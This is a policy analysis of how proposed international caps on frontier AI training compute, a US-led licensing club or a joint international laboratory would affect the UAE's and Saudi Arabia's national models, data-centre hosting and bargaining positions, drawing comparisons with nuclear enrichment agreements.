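A state that can build its own centrifuges can replace them and run a plant for decades, whereas the Gulf states have to keep buying new chips from abroad. A right to train frontier models is therefore of little use if foreign suppliers stop selling, so Washington could tolerate it more easily than a right to enrich. But a government that feared a cutoff would have a reason to use its chips while they were still competitive, which makes the latent capability in a Gulf data centre less stable than an unused right to enrich.

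Model weights, unlike uranium, can be copied, so if an AI agreement banned only training, a state could still obtain the forbidden capability by copying a foreign model. The agreement would also have to cover possession of certain weights, and a few hard drives would be far harder for inspectors to find than a centrifuge plant.

AI also has no accepted inspectorate. The IAEA has existed since 1957, and Saudi Arabia had to accept its basic inspections as a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the argument with Washington was about how much more to allow. An AI agreement would have to create even basic inspections. Without a widely accepted standard, a refusal would also be harder to interpret. Saudi resistance to the Additional Protocol is suspicious largely because 144 states have accepted it, but a state that rejected a new AI inspectorate could plausibly say that nobody had yet shown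 the inspectors would protect commercial and military secrets.

Saudi Arabia can buy reactor fuel more cheaply than it could make it, so an enrichment plant would need some other explanation. A large AI cluster, however, has obvious commercial uses, and a government could build one without any interest in breakout. The UAE has kept its promise not to enrich uranium for 17 years, but a promise not to train frontier models would be riskier for it. A power station usually refuels every 18 months and can store spare fuel on site, which gives the UAE time to find another supplier if one cuts it off. Online access to an American model provides no such reserve.

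## What different restraint agreements would cost the Gulf states

No restraint agreement on frontier AI exists yet, and any agreement will probably start with the United States and China. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) describes a further understanding in November that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Neither step limits training. If limits follow, the Gulf states may have to respond to terms the two powers have already settled. The designs researchers have published are the best guide to what those terms might be.

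### A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP

The most detailed proposal for a strict agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) keeps this rule.

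Under this limit, Abu Dhabi could not train another model on the scale of its best ones. K2-V2 used about five times the permitted training compute, Falcon 180B nearly four times and K2 Horizon's flagship two and a half times. The much smaller Falcon 40B and Saudi Arabia's 7-billion-parameter ALLaM would fall under the limit, but each used more than 20 times the compute that triggers inspection, so either the United States or China could have blocked them.

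Existing models could keep running. The draft also allows further training of an existing model up to 10²³ FLOP. For K2 Horizon's flagship, with 23.6 billion active parameters, that is enough to train on about 0.7 trillion tokens, twice as many as the K2 Team used in its final fine-tuning. The team could therefore keep adapting the model to Arabic or to government work, but it could not build a successor of the same size.

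The draft would also restrict research. Inspected runs could use only methods on an approved list, and members would have to stop research that makes general-purpose AI more capable. MBZUAI's reputation depends on publishing this kind of research.

The hosting business would do better than the national models. Large data centres could stay where they are, under private ownership, and run permitted models for customers. But each state would have 120 days to declare every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents and its location. A state could not spread its chips over more sites than inspectors could monitor, and the treaty's technical body could order it to consolidate them. These rules would conflict with the UAE's reported plan to disperse and bury its sites.

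Timing also matters to a host, because a state that depends on rent from inference would lose less from an agreement reached before dangerous models exist than from one reached afterwards. Scher and colleagues would leave inference mostly unrestricted because they want to stop training before anyone builds a dangerous model. Once such a model exists, they argue, governments would have to control its use as well. *The Closing Window* (2026), which considers a similar regime, likewise concludes that avoiding dangerous models would cost far less than containing them.

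### Higher caps

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Those with a fixed ceiling on training compute set it at 10²⁴, 10²⁵ or 10²⁷ FLOP. None uses 10²⁶, but that figure is a useful test for the Gulf because it falls between the compute used to train Abu Dhabi's models and that used to train American frontier models.

The 10²⁵ limit comes from *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which sets out a "compute pause button" that governments would operate through chip supply, licensing and controls on the hardware. The physicist Anthony Aguirre proposed 10²⁷ in *Keep the Future Human* (2023). Under his plan, the United States, China and the other countries that can make advanced chips would create an agency, modelled on the IAEA, that could raise or lower the limit.

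On the assumptions used earlier for Stargate UAE, the cluster would reach these limits in the following times:

| Limit on one training run | Models like the UAE's largest so far | First 200 MW reaches the limit in | Full gigawatt reaches the limit in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | under 3 hours | about 20 minutes |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | Allowed | 27 hours | under 4 hours |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | Allowed | 11 days | 34 hours |
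| 10²⁷ FLOP | Allowed | 114 days | 14 days |

A cap of 10²⁶ would allow every model Abu Dhabi has published and leave room for a run almost 20 times the size of K2-V2's. It would still prevent OpenAI from training a leading model on the campus, since three months on the first 200 MW could provide about eight times the limit. A cap of 10²⁴ would forbid both a run the size of K2-V2's and the training of a leading model on the campus. A cap of 10²⁷ would barely restrict a tenant's training on the first 200 MW and would matter only once the full gigawatt was ready.

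A high cap could even help Abu Dhabi relative to its competitors. OpenAI and xAI would have to train smaller models than they do now, while MBZUAI could train much larger ones. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given capability to a third each year, so after three years a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would achieve what takes 27 times as much computation today. An agency with the powers Aguirre describes might lower the limit at the same rate, and a run the size of K2-V2's would then become illegal in less than three years. K2-V2's team could still build an equally good model with less computation and eventually catch up with the leaders, but it could not pass them.

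High caps would also intrude less on a country that wants to keep its sites secret. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, and may miss smaller ones. A hidden cluster of that size could exceed 10²⁴ FLOP in three days but would need more than nine months to exceed 10²⁶. Inspectors enforcing the low cap would have to look inside many small buildings, including some that the UAE would rather not reveal.

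### A licensing club led by the United States

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, came closest to proposing such a club in June 2026. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that AI is moving far faster than political institutions. According to *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026), Amodei wants independent testers to examine every model above a compute threshold, and governments to be able to block any that poses an unacceptable risk, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* adds that a coalition of democracies would share supply chains and deny adversaries access to them.

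Amodei does not propose a fixed number of licences. But if governments can block models and the coalition controls the chips, only a few companies are likely to stay at the frontier, probably including his own, Anthropic. Gulf shareholders in those companies would benefit from the reduced competition. Gulf data centres would also benefit if the licensed companies could train there.

The difficulty would be membership, because neither Gulf state is a democracy and a strict reading of the plan would exclude both. Washington's existing supply-chain coalition is less strict and has admitted the UAE. MBZUAI could keep training models below the threshold, but would need approval from foreign officials to train anything larger.

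The United States already has something close to a licensing system. In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, Lawfare reported in October 2026 that the Commerce Department had used export controls on 12 June to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An Emirati ministry relying on one of Anthropic's models could have lost it for almost three weeks while the UAE was helping the United States in a war.

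### A joint international project

Some researchers have proposed that only an international laboratory should build the most powerful models. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews several versions of this idea. Miotti and Wasil proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium that would develop all models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. In Bilge's version, a joint laboratory would take over development at 10²³ FLOP, and nobody, including the laboratory, could train a model with more than 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

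Both versions would end MBZUAI's independent work on large models. Bilge's version would also rule out a new model on the scale of Falcon 40B, and it sets an upper limit only slightly above GPT-4's estimated training compute. The laboratory might make much better use of that compute than OpenAI did in 2023, but its members would share the benefits of fairly small training runs.

The project would need a site with plenty of power. Abu Dhabi could offer one, but other members might hesitate to put the world's only frontier laboratory within range of Iranian missiles. The UAE and Saudi Arabia could gain more from having their researchers take part than from renting out land, because the researchers would learn to run the largest training jobs, which they can't learn in either country. They could take that knowledge home if the project collapsed.

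The promised benefits are vague. A discussion of a 2023 draft, *International treaty for global compute caps*, quotes a clause under which members would work "in good-faith" to distribute AI's benefits globally. The clause specifies no quantity, date or remedy. The commentator also opposed exempting the consortium from the cap, arguing that if nobody knows how to build such a system safely, it doesn't matter who builds it.

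### The costs compared

| Design | National models | Hosting income | Shares in American laboratories | Access to the best systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of 10²⁴ FLOP | New large models banned, old ones can run | Loses large training runs, keeps inference | Probably fall sharply | Existing models, with little improvement |
| Cap of about 10²⁶ FLOP | Allowed, with room to grow | Loses the largest training runs, keeps inference | Probably fall, but less | Slower improvement, and a smaller gap between leaders and followers |
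| American-led licensing club | Allowed below a threshold, permission needed above it | Could grow if licensed companies may train abroad | Probably rise | Good for accepted partners, but Washington can withdraw it |
| Joint international project | Large models banned outside the project | Loses private training, might gain the project's site | Probably fall, unless the project pays the companies | Depends on sharing rules that nobody has written |

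Hosting involves far more money than the national models. If G42 owns the chips in Stargate UAE and wants to recover their $37.9 billion cost over five years, it needs to earn about $7.6 billion a year, plus the cost of electricity and staff. If tenants used 40% of the cluster for training, and no other customers took that capacity after a ban, G42 would lose roughly $3 billion a year. That is at least 150 times the cost of renting chips to train all six K2 Horizon models. A long lease might shift the loss to OpenAI for a while. The loss would also be smaller if demand for inference grew quickly, as Alexander expects.

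Saudi Arabia would lose less than the UAE at first under any of the four designs. It has trained no model as large as K2-V2, most of its planned data centres do not exist yet, and its known stakes in American laboratories are small. But a cap that froze both countries at their current level would keep Saudi Arabia behind the UAE, and the long dispute over uranium suggests that it would object to that more than to the lost income.

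Neither government could avoid these costs by refusing to sign. Under Aguirre's plan and MIRI's draft, states that stayed outside would have trouble buying advanced chips. Scher and colleagues would add sanctions if necessary, and would let members disrupt a project heading towards superintelligence. China has its own chip factories and might survive an embargo, but the Gulf states have none, so they would probably join any agreement that Washington and Beijing both supported, and bargain over the terms.

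### What Gulf governments have said and signed

Both governments have signed two general statements about the dangers of AI, neither of which limits training. The first was the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. They signed it at the first AI safety summit in November 2023, and signed the second, a ministerial statement, in Seoul the following May.

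Abu Dhabi's developers have gone further than its government. G42 and TII were among the 16 organisations that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, promising not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its severe risks within limits they had set themselves. G42's safety framework, published in 2025, provides for pausing work on a model that the company cannot secure well enough. These promises are voluntary, G42 and TII interpret them for themselves, and neither developer has come close to building a model that would test them.

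The UAE's firmer commitments, in the Pax Silica declaration and the chips bargain, concern supply chains and include no published limit on training. Neither Gulf government appears to have said publicly whether it would accept a binding cap.

### The argument that hosting is enough

Spending supports this view most clearly. Stargate UAE will cost nearly 2,000 times as much as the computing power for K2 Horizon. Al-Eqtisadiah reported that the state-backed companies building the Abu Dhabi campus took steps to protect their workers at the height of the war and then carried on building. The cost comparison is not entirely fair, because a follower can train models cheaply and the same chips could serve a national programme later. But a government whose first priority was its own frontier model would surely have spent more than a few tens of millions of dollars training one.

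Official statements mostly describe AI as an industry and a public service. In October 2026 G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, presented AI services as a possible Emirati export, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*. He thought the planned infrastructure could reach about four billion people. That figure measures the reach of the UAE's network connections, and G42 has named no overseas customers. EconoTimes reports that the government has set no official target for replacing energy exports with AI. The government's formal goal, announced in April 2026, is to use AI agents in half of its sectors, services and operations within two years.

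G42 could pursue both aims with OpenAI's models. An exporter of AI services might still prefer to own the model, since a supplier can raise its price or forbid sales to certain countries. Peng's remarks therefore support this reading but don't settle the question.

Outside analysts usually think the Gulf states want to become indispensable. AGSI describes Saudi Arabia and the UAE as positioning themselves to take on some of the computing that Silicon Valley cannot easily build at home. *The AI alliance rewriting Washington’s Gulf strategy* (2026), an analysis in the Saudi newspaper Arab News, presents the Gulf states as partners in AI's physical infrastructure, whose value to Washington no longer depends only on oil, shipping lanes and bases. A state can become important in this way without training any AI models.

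Such a state might still refuse to sign. A government that wants to be indispensable wants bargaining power, and permanently giving up an option reduces it, as Saudi Arabia's stance on uranium illustrates. Satisfied hosts would probably accept a cap that was temporary or well above their own models. They would have more reason to resist a permanent cap at 10²⁴, even if they had no plans to exceed it.

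### Trump's threat to tax data centres abroad

The argument also assumes American companies will remain free to build in the Gulf. On 20 November 2026 President Trump told a news conference that the United States would put "a tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres in other countries. He singled out a project in Finland and admitted he had not yet told his own officials (Mollman, 2026, *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*). He gave no rate, date or list of companies.

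Trump's stated reason was that China would otherwise take the data centres. He also had a domestic reason, as anger about data centres had just helped the Democrats in the midterm elections. *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries* (Daly and Cooper, 2026) reports that he urged American towns to accept data centres and make the developers pay for them.

Even a moderate tax would outweigh the Gulf's cheap electricity. A 10% charge on the cost of Stargate UAE would be $3.8 billion, more than 14 years of the electricity savings in the earlier example. Which projects the tax covered would depend on its wording. G42 is building Stargate UAE and probably owns the chips, so a tax on American builders might not apply to it, but a tax on American users would. The rest of the Abu Dhabi campus is more exposed, because American companies expect to own most of the computers there.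 In Saudi Arabia, the tax could apply to xAI's planned 500 MW site and Amazon's investment in Riyadh.

MEED's *Trump tax threat clouds Gulf data centre outlook* (2026) describes a new policy risk for $153 billion of planned projects in the region. Essaid's *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* (2026) suggests that the uncertainty could instead give Gulf technology companies an advantage if Humain and Core42 served customers whom American companies had left behind. They would still need American chips.

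The threat conflicts with Trump's agreement of May 2025, which invited American companies to build in Abu Dhabi, and with the chip privileges of July 2026. He may exempt the Gulf or drop the idea. But a host must now allow that Washington may keep selling it chips while discouraging the tenants who were supposed to use them. Hosting therefore looks like a less dependable substitute for domestic capability than it did before the news conference.

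### The argument that the Gulf states are hedging

Abu Dhabi's national models are the best evidence of hedging, because the official emphasis on sovereignty suggests that the government wants a fallback it controls. The evidence that Saudi Arabia is hedging is weaker, since Humain ordered its largest model from a Chinese company.

Doubts about access give both states a reason to keep a reserve. The withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June showed that customers can lose a supplier even when they have no dispute with it. Trump has also said that the most advanced AI must remain in American hands (Rainey 2026, *Trump Defends Data Centers, Threatens to Tax Companies That Build Them Outside*).

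The laboratories may hold back their best systems for their own reasons. Axios reported on 24 November 2026, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that Anthropic and OpenAI have internal models far more powerful than their public ones. Some staff want to keep future models for internal use only. If that happened, even a rich, friendly government could not buy access to the frontier. Developers that learn from other companies' models, as the K2 Team does, would also find it harder to catch up because they could not use the best ones.

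However, a reserve such as K2 Horizon does not have to be at the frontier. The Week's *How the Gulf has emerged the newest battleground in global AI race* (2026) points to cheap, capable open models from China, which Gulf states can use as another form of insurance without choosing sides. It also describes Gulf governments as drawing on American investment and Chinese infrastructure at once, which is more a hedge between suppliers than an attempt to replace them.

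A state hedging in this way could accept a cap of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶, because neither would stop it from maintaining and improving a reserve. It would have good reason to reject 10²⁴, which would slowly make its team obsolete. Only a government determined to match the leading laboratories would need to reject every cap, and Abu Dhabi's training runs so far are too small to suggest that it is one. But if American companies did stop selling their best models, a modest reserve would be less useful and the case for a larger programme would be stronger.

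### What could persuade them to sign

The obvious offer is guaranteed access to American models. The guarantee would be of little use if it covered only an online service, or only the public versions of models that the laboratories keep improving in private. A stronger guarantee would place an encrypted copy of an agreed model in the Gulf and let a neutral body release the key if the supplier cut off service without good cause. Laboratories would resist this for fear of theft. Under a strict cap, the copy would at least stay useful, because no much better model would replace it.

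A share of computing capacity would help Saudi Arabia more than the UAE, which already has chips on the way. A dependable supply of new chips would help both, since neither G42 nor Humain has a lasting right to buy them. Under MIRI's draft, the strictest of the four agreements, chip sales between members would be approved by default, subject to tracking and 14 days' notice. Humain might therefore buy chips more easily than it does today, although it could not use them to train a large model.

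Scher and colleagues also mention security as an inducement. The UAE already has reason to want a defence commitment and interceptors, which would also make it safer to tell inspectors where the data centres are. The United States would bear nearly all the cost, and only it can decide whether Gulf restraint on AI is worth that much.

The Gulf states would lose less under equal treatment, but Washington would have to offer every state outside the group of leading developers the same limit and refuse all exceptions. The UAE's equal-terms clause on uranium shows how much equal treatment can matter to the country that signs first. Israel would be the hardest case because it is a stronger AI power than either Gulf state, and Saudi Arabia would be unlikely to accept a lower limit than Israel's. MIRI's draft already gives the United States and China a veto that no other country has, so the best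 available offer would be equality among the remaining states.

The right to train below a limit is probably the least burdensome inducement. A limit of 10²⁵ FLOP is almost twice what K2-V2 used, so neither country would have to stop anything it is known to be doing. The risk would fall on outsiders, because the team would stay in practice and improving methods would make each permitted run more powerful. Inspectors could restrict the methods, as in MIRI's draft, but the UAE would then need Chinese and American approval for its research, which would be a major concession for a programme built in the name of sovereignty.

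A way to leave would make all these offers easier to accept. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends a fixed initial term, after which a new organisation would set conditions for relaxing the limits. Members could leave earlier in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. He argues that states are more likely to join, and less likely to cheat, if they can leave when their view of the risks changes.

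Finke chose a four-month notice period partly because that is the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre. He was considering a country that was well behind, stayed outside the agreement and had just bought the chips. A member that already hosted a large cluster would not need to build one. If the UAE gave notice and then took over the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE, it could complete as much computation as Grok 4's training used within 57 days of the notice expiring. The other members would have about six months' warning in all, so they would probably want a longer notice period for countries with large data centres, or a right to remove the chips before the exit took effect.
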